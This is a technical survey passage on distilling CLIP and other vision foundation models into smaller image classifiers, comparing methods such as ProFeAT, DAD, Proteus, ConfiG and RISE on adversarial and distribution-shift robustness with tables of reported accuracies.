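Two studies that don't use CLIP compare clean and adversarially trained teachers more directly. In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) pretrain the teacher with SimCLR, which trains a model without labels to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same image and different vectors to different images. The student has the same architecture and starts from the teacher's weights. After distillation, they freeze the student and train a linear classifier on its features with labelled clean images.

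Addepalli and colleagues argue that a student should not copy a clean teacher's features too closely, because features tuned for SimCLR's task are not the ones a robust classifier needs. They therefore add a projection layer, a small network that SimCLR already uses on top of the encoder during pretraining. The student can match the teacher after this layer while its own features underneath differ. With $f$ for the features, $p$ for the output of the projection layer, and cosine similarity as the measure, the loss is half the sum of

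$$-\cos\big(T_f(x),S_f(x)\big)-\beta\cos\big(S_f(x),S_f(x')\big)$$

and the same expression with $p$ in place of $f$. The first term copies the teacher on clean images, and the second keeps the student's output stable under attack. The attack lowers the student's similarity to the teacher in $p$ and to its own clean features in $f$.

The table shows their CIFAR-100 tests at 8/255, before they added their other improvements. Both networks are WideResNets with 46 million parameters. The attack is GAMA, which is faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results.

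| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, attacked | Projection layer | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, clean | 70.85 | 0 | no | 50.71 | 24.63 |
| SimCLR, clean | 70.85 | 0 | yes | 57.51 | 24.10 |
| TRADES, adversarially trained | 59.88 | 25.89 | no | 54.86 | 27.17 |

The clean SimCLR teacher had no robust accuracy, yet its student reached about 24%, which shows how much robustness the student can gain from its own adversarial training. The TRADES teacher's student had 2.5 points more robust accuracy. The projection layer did not narrow this gap and only raised clean accuracy. Unlike the SimCLR teacher, the TRADES teacher was trained with labels, which may explain part of its advantage.

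The complete method adds the new attack, strong image augmentations for the student and weak ones for the teacher. It reached 61.05% clean accuracy and 27.41% under GAMA, about as robust as the student trained from the TRADES teacher without these augmentations. Under AutoAttack, the WideResNet student scored 26.81%, compared with 25.72% for the same network trained with TRADES alone. With a ResNet-18, a smaller network, the clean teacher offered no gain over supervised adversarial training on labelled data. ProFeAT scored 22.61% and TRADES 23.14%, and ProFeAT's clean accuracy was 5.6 points lower.

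The evidence against clean teachers is stronger for students with certified robustness, where a verifier proves that no perturbation within the radius can change the prediction. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains such students partly with interval bounds. If a pixel can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the network multiplies it by 2, the result must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Carrying these ranges through every layer gives a guaranteed but pessimistic range for the output. The training loss combines the worst case in this range with the output on an actual adversarial example.

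De Palma adds a distillation term that approximates

$$\max_{\Vert x'-x\Vert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \big\Vert h_S(x')-h_T(x)\big\Vert_2^2$$

where $h$ is the activation before the last layer. This has the same form as FARE's loss, including a teacher that sees only the clean image. The difference is that the teacher here has had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, certified accuracy rose from 26.45% to 27.61%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, only clean accuracy improved. Teacher and student in these experiments were the same seven-layer network.

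Teachers with standard training gave worse results, and De Palma concludes that the teacher's robustness is essential. The adversarially trained teachers had much less certified robustness than their students, 1.2% against 64.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 17.4% against 32.6% on TinyImageNet, so the students were not simply copying that property. In a variant that compared teacher and student only on clean images, the student did about as well, with 64.50% certified accuracy against 64.60%. The benefit seems to come from the kind of features that adversarial training produces, even when the distillation term involves no perturbation. A more robust teacher did not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 teacher had about four points more robust accuracy than the seven-layer teacher, but its student had 1.3 points less certified accuracy.

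These students learned from scratch and were tested on the dataset they had trained on. The closest equivalent test with CLIP is in the proxy-robustness study, which replaced its ordinary ViT-B/16 teacher with one adversarially fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. The student's robust accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 31.30% to 51.88%, but its average over nine other datasets fell from 43.2% to 25.6%. This resembles the earlier comparison in which TeCoA, which trains on labels, did better on ImageNet, while FARE, which matches the original CLIP, preserved more performance on other datasets. A clean CLIP teacher may therefore be the better choice when the student must handle unfamiliar classes, and a robust one when the task is fixed. However, the robust teacher was fine-tuned on only 200 classes, and the study did not try one made robust on the full ImageNet. It also measured robustness with the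 same ten-step PGD that overstated HPT-GPD's robustness.

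## Passing CLIP's robustness to distribution shift on to ImageNet classifiers

CLIP's advantage on unfamiliar kinds of images does not depend on adversarial fine-tuning, so a student could in principle learn it from an unmodified teacher. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, using Discrete Adversarial Distillation (DAD). Their students are ImageNet classifiers trained only on ImageNet images, but many of the tests use sketches, paintings and other renditions. The student therefore has to learn how the teacher handles drawings from the teacher's outputs on photographs. DAD tries to make this easier by also training the student on an altered version of each photograph, generated with the teacher's help.

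### How DAD makes its training images

The teacher $T$ is CLIP used as a zero-shot classifier for ImageNet's classes. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the method

1. finds a perturbation that raises the teacher's loss, as PGD would;
2. rebuilds the perturbed image with a VQGAN, an image autoencoder described below;
3. keeps the rebuilt image only if the teacher still assigns it to class $y$;
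4. stores it for use throughout the student's training.

With $G$ for the VQGAN, the stored image is

$$\hat{x} = G(x+\delta^*), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(T(x+\delta),\,y\big), \qquad \text{kept if } \arg\max_c T_c(\hat{x}) = y$$

A VQGAN has an encoder that turns an image into a grid of vectors, a codebook with a fixed number of learned vectors, and a decoder that produces an image from codebook entries. Between the encoder and decoder, the network replaces each vector in the grid with the nearest codebook entry. If the codebook held only the numbers 0 and 1, an image patch encoded as 0.45 would become 0. A perturbation that moved the value to 0.47 would have no effect there, because the patch would still become 0. If it moved the value to 0.55, the patch would become 1 and the decoder would produce a different image.

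Small pixel noise therefore either disappears or becomes a change that the decoder can produce, such as a different texture. The method doesn't train directly on the perturbed images because texture changes can occur in sketches or new photographs, while this kind of pixel noise does not.

The third step seems to conflict with the first, because the attack searches for images that the teacher gets wrong and the filter then discards them. A strong attack leaves an ordinary CLIP with almost no accuracy, so very few images would pass the filter if the VQGAN did not undo most of the damage. The teacher classifies the remaining images correctly, so they are better described as photographs altered toward the teacher's weak spots than as adversarial examples in the usual sense. The filter helps remove images whose labels no longer fit. If the VQGAN turned a wolf into something more like a husky,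 the original label would be wrong, and the filter would probably discard the image.

### The objective and its cost

The student trains on the original image and the rebuilt one. Leaving out the weights, the objective has three terms:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),y\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\Vert\,S(x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(T(\hat{x})\,\Vert\,S(\hat{x})\big)$$

The first is ordinary training on labels, the second is ordinary distillation, and the third repeats the distillation on the rebuilt image. In ARD and FARE, the teacher gets the clean image and the student gets the perturbed one. Here both get the same image, which is safe because the filter has removed the images that the teacher misclassifies.

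DAD needs only one attack per image because the perturbation depends on the teacher, which never changes. Standard adversarial training needs a new attack at every training step. Suppose an attack takes ten gradient steps, training lasts 100 epochs, and one pass through the teacher takes as much compute as five through the student. Adversarial training then needs 1,000 student passes per image for attacks, while DAD needs the equivalent of 50 and can reuse the stored images for a second student.

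Zhou and colleagues call the overhead negligible compared with standard adversarial training and, more cautiously elsewhere, minor compared with similar techniques. The overhead is larger compared with ordinary distillation, because the student processes two pictures instead of one. In the example above, this adds another 100 passes per image.

### Two CLIP teachers for the same student

The choice of teacher made a large difference. The table gives the accuracy (%) of a ViT-B student trained with DAD and, below it, the zero-shot accuracy that Schlarmann and colleagues measured for CLIP ViT-L/14.

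| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B student, CLIP ResNet-101 teacher | 81.2 | 48.7 | 34.5 |
| ViT-B student, CLIP ViT-L teacher | 79.6 | 65.1 | 46.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 74.9 | 87.9 | 59.6 |

Replacing the smaller CLIP with the larger one raised the student's accuracy by 16.4 points on ImageNet-R and 11.6 on ImageNet-Sketch, but lowered it by 1.6 on ImageNet. Effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it, rose by more than these gains, because an ordinary model with lower ImageNet accuracy should also do worse on the shifted sets.

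The student is still well short of its teacher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Relative to the first row, distilling from the better teacher closed 42% of the gap to CLIP's own accuracy on ImageNet-R and 46% on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet itself the student beat both, which is unsurprising because it trained on ImageNet's labels and the zero-shot teacher did not.

Zhou and colleagues present these gains as evidence against the view that larger models do not make better teachers. In a different setting, *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) supports that view. Zhang, Ma and colleagues distilled DINOv2, a family of models that Meta pretrained on 142 million images without labels or captions, into a ViT-S. The student's average accuracy over 12 specialised datasets of subjects such as aircraft and bird species was 85.8% with a base-size teacher,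 82.2% with a large one and 80.6% with a giant one.

They suspect the cause is the layer that translates between the student's short feature vectors and the teacher's longer ones, which may lose more information as the difference in length grows. DAD avoids this problem because it matches class probabilities, and every ImageNet classifier has 1,000 of those, so the two results may both be right.

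### How much a strong teacher does without altered images

Zhang, Ma and colleagues' Proteus trains only on ImageNet, like DAD, but never attacks or rebuilds an image. The student starts from random weights and learns to match the teacher's internal features through three squared-distance losses. The first compares the vectors that summarise the whole image, the second compares all the features, and the third compares the student's predictions for hidden patches with the teacher's features for those patches. After 300 epochs, Zhang, Ma and colleagues freeze the student and train a linear classifier on top with ImageNet's labels.

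Their baseline is DeiT, a standard recipe for training vision transformers on ImageNet with a conventional convolutional network, RegNetY, as teacher.

| Student | Method and teacher | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | DeiT, RegNetY | 74.5 | 36.6 | 22.6 | 7.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | Proteus, DINOv2-S | 75.2 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| ViT-S | DeiT, RegNetY | 81.2 | 46.5 | 32.0 | 20.7 |
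| ViT-S | Proteus, DINOv2-B | 81.8 | 51.0 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| ViT-B | DeiT, RegNetY | 83.4 | 50.7 | 36.0 | 29.6 |
| ViT-B | Proteus, DINOv2-L | 84.9 | 63.4 | 51.0 | 52.4 |

The ViT-B distilled from CLIP ResNet-101 with DAD scores lower than DeiT's ViT-B in all three columns the two tables share, so a weak CLIP teacher was no better than a conventional one. The student of CLIP ViT-L scores 14.4 points higher than DeiT on ImageNet-R and 10.1 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch, but 3.8 points lower on ImageNet.

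Proteus does about as well as DAD does with the better of its teachers. It scores 1.7 points lower on ImageNet-R, 4.9 higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 5.3 higher on ImageNet. The comparison is loose because the teachers and training recipes differ, and Proteus uses slightly smaller image patches than DeiT. Still, it shows that a student can gain this much robustness to shift from a strong teacher and unaltered ImageNet images. The teacher probably contributes more to DAD's result than the attack and the VQGAN do.

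On ImageNet-Sketch, Proteus's lead over DeiT shrinks as the student gets smaller, from 15.0 points with a ViT-B to 7.8 with a ViT-S and 4.1 with a ViT-Tiny. The teachers also get smaller, so these results can't separate the effects of student and teacher size. Either way, the students small enough for a phone, which most need distillation, gained least.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also tested whether the label term helps. They trained a ViT-S with different losses and measured accuracy on ImageNet and on the 12 specialised datasets:

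| Loss | ImageNet | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and the teacher's probabilities | 80.3 | 71.5 |
| Teacher's probabilities only | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| Teacher's feature vector only | 81.7 | 85.3 |

DAD trains the student on labels and class probabilities, both of which tie it to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. This matters less for a classifier that will only face those categories, since the shifted ImageNet sets keep the same classes and the 12 datasets measure something else. But dropping the labels raised accuracy on ImageNet too, so a version of DAD without its first term seems worth trying.

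### Resistance to attack

The word "adversarial" in DAD's name refers to how it makes the extra images. In their summary of the work, Zhou and colleagues claim gains in out-of-distribution robustness and clean accuracy, and make no claim about adversarial accuracy. The design gives little reason to expect much adversarial robustness. The students in the previous section got theirs by training against attacks on themselves, whereas DAD's attacks target the teacher. The VQGAN then removes most of the pixel noise, and the filter discards the images on which the attack worked.

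*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's robustness advantage over standard models is mostly on natural shifts, so an ordinary CLIP has little advantage to pass on for other kinds of shift. It also found that learning better text prompts for the classes made little difference.

*Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) tests one student for robustness to both adversarial attacks and distribution shift. The teacher is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and the student is an ImageNet ResNet-50. After 120 epochs of training, the student beat an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on every test, including PGD, the two gradient attacks from AutoAttack, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. The baseline is weak for the attacks, because ordinary training gives little robustness to them.

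### What DAD's theory establishes

Zhou and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for using a robust teacher to make the altered images. Its key lemma bounds how far two augmentations (ways of altering the training images) can differ, which is weaker than what the argument needs.

Write $a_T$ for the augmentation made with the teacher, $a_0$ for a rival, and $d$ for the distance between them. A lemma of this form says that

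$$d(a_T, a_0) \le B$$

for some $B$. Swapping the two augmentations leaves the statement unchanged, so it cannot favour either. Suppose the bound implies that the two resulting students differ by at most five points on ImageNet-Sketch. The teacher's augmentation could then be five points better, five points worse or anywhere in between. To recommend it, one would need an inequality with a direction, such as a proof that the student's error on shifted data is lower with $a_T$ than with $a_0$. A small $B$ would even count against the method, since it would mean that the choice of augmentation hardly matters.

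A decomposition from later work helps to show where such a proof would have to come from. Popp, Laube and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation*, split the difference between the student's true error on the test distribution and its distillation loss on the training images into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{test}}(S) - R^{D}_{\text{train}}(S) = \underbrace{\big[\mathcal{R}_{\text{test}}(S)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{train}}(S)\big]}_{\Omega} + \underbrace{\big[\mathcal{R}_{\text{train}}(S)-R^{D}_{\text{train}}(S)\big]}_{\Psi}$$

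Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected loss against the true labels and $R^D$ is the average loss against the teacher's probabilities. $\Psi$ depends on how accurate the teacher is on the kind of images the student trains on, and earlier distillation theory covers this term. $\Omega$ depends on how the training and test images differ. A better teacher alone does not reduce $\Omega$. To reduce it, the altered images have to cover some of what the test images contain and the training images lack, but a bound on the distance between two augmentations does not depend on the test images.

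None of this means that the method fails. The evidence for it is experimental, and the theory adds little to that evidence.

### Why students fall short of the teacher

A student that matched CLIP's features perfectly on photographs might also share CLIP's robustness. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Feature Contamination*, using a student with the same architecture as the teacher so that size was not an obstacle. They trained the student from random weights to minimise the Euclidean distance between its feature vectors and the teacher's, then trained a linear classifier on each model's features and compared effective robustness. The experiments covered six pretrained models and eight datasets, five of them shifted versions of ImageNet.

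The students nearly matched their teachers on ordinary test images, but on the shifted ImageNet sets they closed only about half the gap in effective robustness between standard models and the pretrained ones. They did even worse on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs, and on DomainNet, which mixes styles such as clip art and painting. DAD's 42% and 46% are measured in raw accuracy and from a different starting point, but they are similar in size. This suggests that much of the shortfall in DAD's ViT-B would remain even if the student were as large as the teacher.

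Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain the shortfall with a property of networks that they call feature contamination. In their model, each image is a sum of features $m_j$, which are perpendicular to one another. Core features determine the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and background features have nothing to do with it:

$$x = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{core}} y\,z_j m_j + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{background}} z_j m_j$$

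The weights $z_j$ lie between 0 and 1 in training, but the background weights lie between −1 and 0 in the shifted test data. This shift would not affect a classifier that ignored the background.

A network trained by gradient descent does not ignore it. Take a neuron that computes $\max(0, w\cdot x)$ and counts as evidence for class $+1$. Early in training, the update to its weight on a background feature is proportional to the average of $y\,z_j$ over the images that activate the neuron. Suppose the two classes are equally common, $z_j$ averages 0.5, and the neuron is active on 90% of the positive images and 30% of the negative ones. The average contribution is then

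$$\tfrac12(0.9)(0.5) - \tfrac12(0.3)(0.5) = 0.15$$

so the neuron learns to respond to the background. A linear unit is active on every image, and the two halves cancel to zero. When the background weights turn negative at test time, the neuron's response to positive images drops and the classifier makes mistakes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks and show that linear networks don't have the problem. Whether it explains the result for large vision transformers is less certain, though they give some evidence from deep networks as well.

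They considered a simpler explanation, that CLIP saw images like the test images during pretraining and the student did not, but rejected it because an earlier study found that CLIP stays robust after similar images are removed from its pretraining data. A later result suggests they rejected it too quickly, at least for drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP models on different parts of LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a model trained on natural images was much closer in effective robustness to an ImageNet classifier than a model trained on renditions was. On shifted test sets of natural photographs, the choice of training data barely mattered.

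These are also the two sets on which DAD's better teacher helped most in the figures above. If CLIP is good at recognizing drawings because it saw many of them in training, a student trained on ImageNet learns that skill only indirectly, from the teacher's outputs on photographs. Altering the photographs with a VQGAN would not add many drawings.

### Choosing images on which student and teacher disagree

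Popp, Laube and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which whole groups of images are missing from the training set. Their teacher was a CLIP ViT-L/14, and the student was a ViT-Tiny pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. In one test the student learned to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, but its 250 training images per class showed only young blond women and old men who were not blond. In another it learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with every waterbird in the training set shown against water and every landbird against land. A third test used photographs of six sports, with different places in training and testing.

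Plain distillation failed on groups missing from the training set. The student got 53.4% on the worst group of celebrity images, compared with the teacher's 91.9%, and 13.0% on the worst group of bird images, compared with 93.8%. The student and teacher disagreed on 2,351 of the celebrity test images, and 96% of these were from the missing groups. This suggested that disagreements could show what the student was missing, even if the groups weren't known in advance.

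Their method, ConfiG, uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to edit training images. It adjusts the generator's inputs to minimise

$$S_y(\tilde{x})^2 + \big(1 - T_y(\tilde{x})\big)^2$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the edited image and $y$ the class it should show. If the teacher gives that class 0.95 and the student gives it 0.20, the loss is 0.04. If both give it 0.95, the loss is 0.91, and if both give it 0.20, the loss is 0.68. The search therefore heads for images that clearly show the class to the teacher and fool the student, such as a young man with blond hair.

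DAD's attack does nearly the opposite. It looks for images that are hard for the teacher, without considering which are hard for the student. This is more practical because one stored set of images works for every student, while ConfiG first has to train a throwaway student on the biased data and then search against it. Popp and colleagues did not compare the two directly in their main comparison, which used six other methods that edit images with diffusion models. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

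| Training images for the ViT-Tiny student | Celebrities, worst group | Birds, worst group | Sports, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, random crops | 53.4 | 13.0 | 37.7 |
| Diff-Mix, a rival editing method | 70.6 | 32.1 | 59.3 |
| ConfiG | 88.2 | 39.5 | 58.7 |
| Real images, stronger crops, flips and MixUp | 74.4 | 37.2 | 61.7 |
| ConfiG, stronger crops, flips and MixUp | 90.0 | 51.6 | 68.8 |
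| CLIP teacher | 91.9 | 93.8 | 95.7 |

ConfiG nearly matched the teacher on the celebrity images but stayed more than 40 points behind it on the bird images. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and adds almost no compute, gave most of the same gain on the bird images and did better than ConfiG alone on the sports images. Methods that use generated or rebuilt images should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses strong ordinary augmentation. Adding ConfiG to MixUp still improved results in all three tests.

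On the sports data, a much better teacher made almost no difference. When Popp and colleagues replaced the CLIP teacher with a weaker one that scored only 59.6%, the score of the student trained on real images fell only from 37.7% to 36.7%. With DAD, a much better teacher raised the student's score on ImageNet-R by 16 points. The sports student had 600 training images, compared with more than a million for DAD's, and this was apparently too few to transfer much of the better teacher's advantage.

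On a reduced ImageNet with 100 classes and 100 images per class, ConfiG raised a ViT-Tiny's accuracy from 71.5% to 80.0% and a ViT-S's from 86.5% to 91.7%. The teacher, BEiTv2-B, had been trained on all of ImageNet. The best other image-generation method reached 78.4% and 91.0%, so ConfiG's advantage was 1.6 points for the smaller student and 0.7 points for the larger one.

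## Small students tested on unseen classes and image styles

DAD's students choose among the 1,000 categories they trained on, so tests on sketches and paintings change only how those categories look. CLIP can also recognise a category that someone adds later by typing its name. Two papers from ICCV 2023, a computer-vision conference, kept using CLIP's text vectors while training a smaller image model, which they tested on two kinds of shift.

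In a class shift, the test pictures come from the same kind of source as the training pictures but show new categories. For example, a student trained on 100 bird species might have to name 100 others. In a style shift, the categories stay the same but their appearance changes, for example from photographs to cartoons. Papers call both "out-of-distribution", but the student's task differs. Under a style shift, the student has already trained with the text vector of every class and only has to place an unusual picture near a familiar vector. Under a class shift, it has to place pictures near text vectors it didn't train with.

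### Copying CLIP's image space into a ResNet-18

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability*, studied class shift. Their teacher is a CLIP ViT-L/14 and their main student is a ResNet-18. They used six datasets covering birds, cars, flowers, food, scenes and a subset of ImageNet, and split each dataset's classes into seen and unseen. They started the student from random weights because pretraining on labelled images might have exposed it to some of the "unseen" classes. The student has no text encoder, so it classifies by comparing its image vector with the teacher's text vectors.

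The basic loss, $L_{\text{text}}$, is TeCoA's loss without the attack. It trains the student to tell the seen classes apart, but gives it no information about the rest of the teacher's space. An obvious addition is the squared distance between the student's and teacher's vectors for the same image, but the student cannot make this distance small. Even when it was trained on this distance alone, the two vectors were still 28° apart on average for food pictures and 35° for scenes. The angles were about the same when a ResNet-50 was trained to match CLIP's own ResNet-50, so the student's size does not explain the mismatch.

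If some error is unavoidable, its direction matters. Suppose the student's vector for a cheesecake photograph is at squared distance 0.30 from the teacher's vector for that photograph, but only 0.25 from the teacher's vector for a pizza. The student will probably answer "pizza". Li, Fang and colleagues therefore added a contrastive loss, which rewards the student for being closer to the right teacher vector than to the others. With $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ for the student's and the teacher's image vectors and $\tau$ for the temperature, it is

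$$L_{\text{image}} = -\ln\frac{\exp(-\Vert S(x)-T(x)\Vert^2/\tau)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(-\Vert S(x)-T(x')\Vert^2/\tau)}$$

The paper prints the fraction without the negative logarithm, and minimising that would push the student away from its target. With a temperature of 0.1 and only these two images, the cheesecake's loss is about 0.97. If its vector's squared distance to the target doubled to 0.60 and its squared distance to the pizza became 1.20, the loss would still fall to about 0.002.

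The trained students behaved the same way. With the text and contrastive losses, the angle between the student's and teacher's features on food pictures grew to 69°. This student still classified unseen classes better than one trained to minimise squared distance.

A third loss preserves the teacher's ranking of the text vectors for each image. It is the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's class probabilities, restricted to the teacher's 256 most likely classes and to images that the teacher classifies correctly. Five of the six datasets have 200 seen classes or fewer, so the 256-class limit has no effect on them. On those datasets, the loss is ordinary distillation with a filter much like the one DAD applies to its rebuilt images.

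### Richer class descriptions

The text vectors come from short phrases such as "a photo of a lotus", which give little information about what a lotus looks like. Li, Fang and colleagues had ChatGPT write a sentence on the shape and appearance of each class, such as the large round leaves and pale petals of a lotus, and added it to the phrase. The description of an unseen flower can then share attributes with descriptions of flowers in the training set, so the student can use what it learned about petals and leaves.

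They also tried captions that another model wrote for individual training images. Many were too general to help. One described an Acura Integra as a white car parked in a field, which would fit hundreds of other car models. In a third variant, they also adjusted the prompt while training the student.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six datasets. The last column gives accuracy after further training on five labelled images per unseen class. Rows two to four use $L_{\text{text}}$ plus the losses named, and the last three student rows add to the setup in row four.

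| ResNet-18 student | Seen classes | Unseen, zero-shot | Unseen, five images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{text}}$ only | 65.4 | 12.8 | 30.3 |
| Squared distance | 67.4 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| $L_{\text{image}}$ | 67.3 | 19.8 | 38.7 |
| $L_{\text{image}}$ and text ranking | 68.7 | 21.7 | 40.5 |
| ChatGPT descriptions | 68.9 | 23.6 | 41.2 |
| ChatGPT descriptions and captions | 69.4 | 24.1 | 41.5 |
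| ChatGPT descriptions and learned prompts | 69.3 | 19.8 | 42.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 76.4 | 79.1 | |

The complete method nearly doubled zero-shot accuracy on unseen classes, from 12.8% to 24.1%, and most of that gain came from the contrastive loss. Descriptions added about two points, and captions half a point more. Descriptions raised accuracy on flowers from 14.6% to 17.6% but hardly helped on cars. Asking ChatGPT for more detail did not reliably improve the results. Learned prompts adapted well to new classes after a few examples, but they overfit the seen classes and did poorly without examples. On birds, they cut zero-shot accuracy from 21.6% to 9.2%.

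The best student comes within seven points of its teacher, CLIP, on the seen classes but is 55 points behind on the unseen ones. It has learned something general, since guessing among the unseen classes would score only about 1%. But it closes only 17% of the gap between the text-only baseline and CLIP.

The vectors show the same thing. Li, Fang and colleagues measured how often the student's vector for an image was closer to the teacher's vector for that image than to the teacher's vector for any other image. The contrastive loss raised this share from 3% to 31% on the seen flowers and from 0.4% to 2.2% on the unseen flowers.

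The comparison is somewhat unfair to the student, because CLIP probably saw many of the "unseen" classes during pretraining. CLIP's own ResNet-50 scored 64.1% on these classes, a much larger lead than its size advantage over a ResNet-18 would suggest. The amount and variety of training data probably matter more here than network size. The car students trained on only 2,874 images and the ImageNet subset had about 314,000, while CLIP trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

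A ViT-B/32 student did worse than the ResNet-18 despite having many more parameters. It reached over 90% accuracy on its training images but scored 15.4% on unseen scenes, compared with 24.0% for the ResNet-18. A transformer trained from scratch usually needs more images than these datasets contain.

Five labelled images per class improve accuracy on unseen classes more than all the changes to the losses. They raise it to about 42%, while an ordinary classifier trained without CLIP reaches 27.6% with the same images. The student's image encoder has to keep training, though. When Li, Fang and colleagues froze it and classified by similarity to the five examples, accuracy on unseen birds was 24.4% instead of 40.4%. They also trained the student on examples from half of the unseen flower classes. Its accuracy on those rose from 25.1% to 62.8%, and on the other half it stayed at about 18%.

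Their last experiment shows how a student can seem to improve by ignoring new objects. A simulated robot has to identify which of 26 household objects are in a pile, and 13 of the 26 never appeared in training. For these 13, adding ChatGPT's descriptions raised zero-shot accuracy from 76.3% to 83.0%. But the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly answering "absent", fell from 23.7% to 11.7%. Most objects are absent from any one pile, so a student that usually answers "absent" gets high accuracy. With examples from 50 scenes, the F1 score rose to 50.7%.

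### Using text to hold a class together across styles

The second ICCV paper, *A Sentence Speaks a Thousand Images* by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, studies style shift. Its method, RISE (Regularized Invariance with Semantic Embeddings), distills CLIP into a smaller model and adds a penalty that keeps the student's image vectors close to CLIP's text vectors for descriptions of those images. The penalty uses text because a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" has one vector, while the vectors for pictures of dogs vary widely with style, lighting and pose.

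The penalty has two forms. The absolute form pulls an image vector toward its text vector, so a sketch of a dog moves toward the vector for "dog". The relative form only requires the image vector to be placed correctly in relation to the surrounding vectors, so the sketch can stay further from "dog" as long as it is, for instance, nearer to "dog" than to "horse". This choice resembles the one between squared distance and contrast in the ResNet-18 experiments, except that the fixed points are now sentence vectors instead of the teacher's image vectors.

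Addepalli, Asokan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification*, tested whether text is a steadier reference than images. They used CLIP ViT-B/16 to classify pictures in an unfamiliar style. Text vectors for each class averaged 73.7% accuracy over four datasets. Averaging CLIP's image vectors for each class from the other styles gave only 58.2%. When the averages came from labelled pictures in the test style itself, accuracy rose to 69.8%, still below the text vectors.

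The advantage of text over image averages varied a lot between datasets. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, text scored 96.1% and image averages 79.0%. On Terra Incognita, which has wildlife-camera pictures grouped into domains by camera location, both scored about 34%, so guidance from text has little benefit there.

They also reran RISE. The standard test for style shift uses five datasets, each divided into four or six domains. A model trains on all domains but one and is tested on the one left out, and the reported accuracy is the average over every choice of left-out domain. The students in the table are ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet. All of them use SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training and improves generalisation by itself. The teacher is a CLIP ViT-B/16. The figures are accuracies in percent.

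| Model | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | VLCS | PACS | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 82.4 | 34.1 | 82.3 | 96.5 | 57.7 | 70.6 |
| Student, no teacher | 83.2 | 50.1 | 80.3 | 90.3 | 56.1 | 72.0 |
| Plain distillation | 82.7 | 48.4 | 80.5 | 91.5 | 56.1 | 71.8 |
| RISE | 83.5 | 52.6 | 83.7 | 93.5 | 56.6 | 74.0 |
| VL2V-ADiP | 85.7 | 55.4 | 81.9 | 94.9 | 59.4 | 75.5 |

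On average, RISE is two points better than the student with no teacher, and plain distillation from CLIP gives no gain. The averages include Terra Incognita, where every student beats CLIP because the students have trained on wildlife pictures and CLIP works only from class names. Without that dataset, the averages are 79.7% for CLIP, 77.5% for the student with no teacher and 79.3% for RISE, so RISE recovers about four-fifths of CLIP's 2.2-point advantage. On PACS, it recovers about half of a six-point advantage. Accuracy on the training domains is nearly the same with RISE (88.9%) as without a teacher (89.3%).

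RISE did less well when the student started from CLIP's weights, averaging 71.5% and scoring below zero-shot CLIP on every dataset except Terra Incognita. Training on a few thousand labelled images seems to damage CLIP's features even when text guides the training, much as fitting a classifier to ImageNet labels lowered CLIP's accuracy on renditions. MIRO, which preserves the pretrained features without distilling from text, reached 76.7% from the same starting weights.

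### Smaller students gain less

VL2V-ADiP is the method that Addepalli, Asokan and colleagues propose. It first trains a linear layer that maps the student's features into CLIP's space while the rest of the student stays frozen, then freezes that layer and trains the rest. With $t_y$ for the text vector of the true class, both stages minimise

$$-\tfrac12\big[\cos(S(x),t_y)+\cos(S(x),T(x))\big]$$

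so the student follows both the text vector of the class and the teacher's vector for the image. CLIP's text vectors then act as the final classifier. Over four datasets, without DomainNet, the full method reached 79.5%. Using only the text vectors gave 75.2% and using only the image vectors gave 70.0%. Doing both stages at once gave 73.2%, probably because the untrained layer disrupted the student's ImageNet features.

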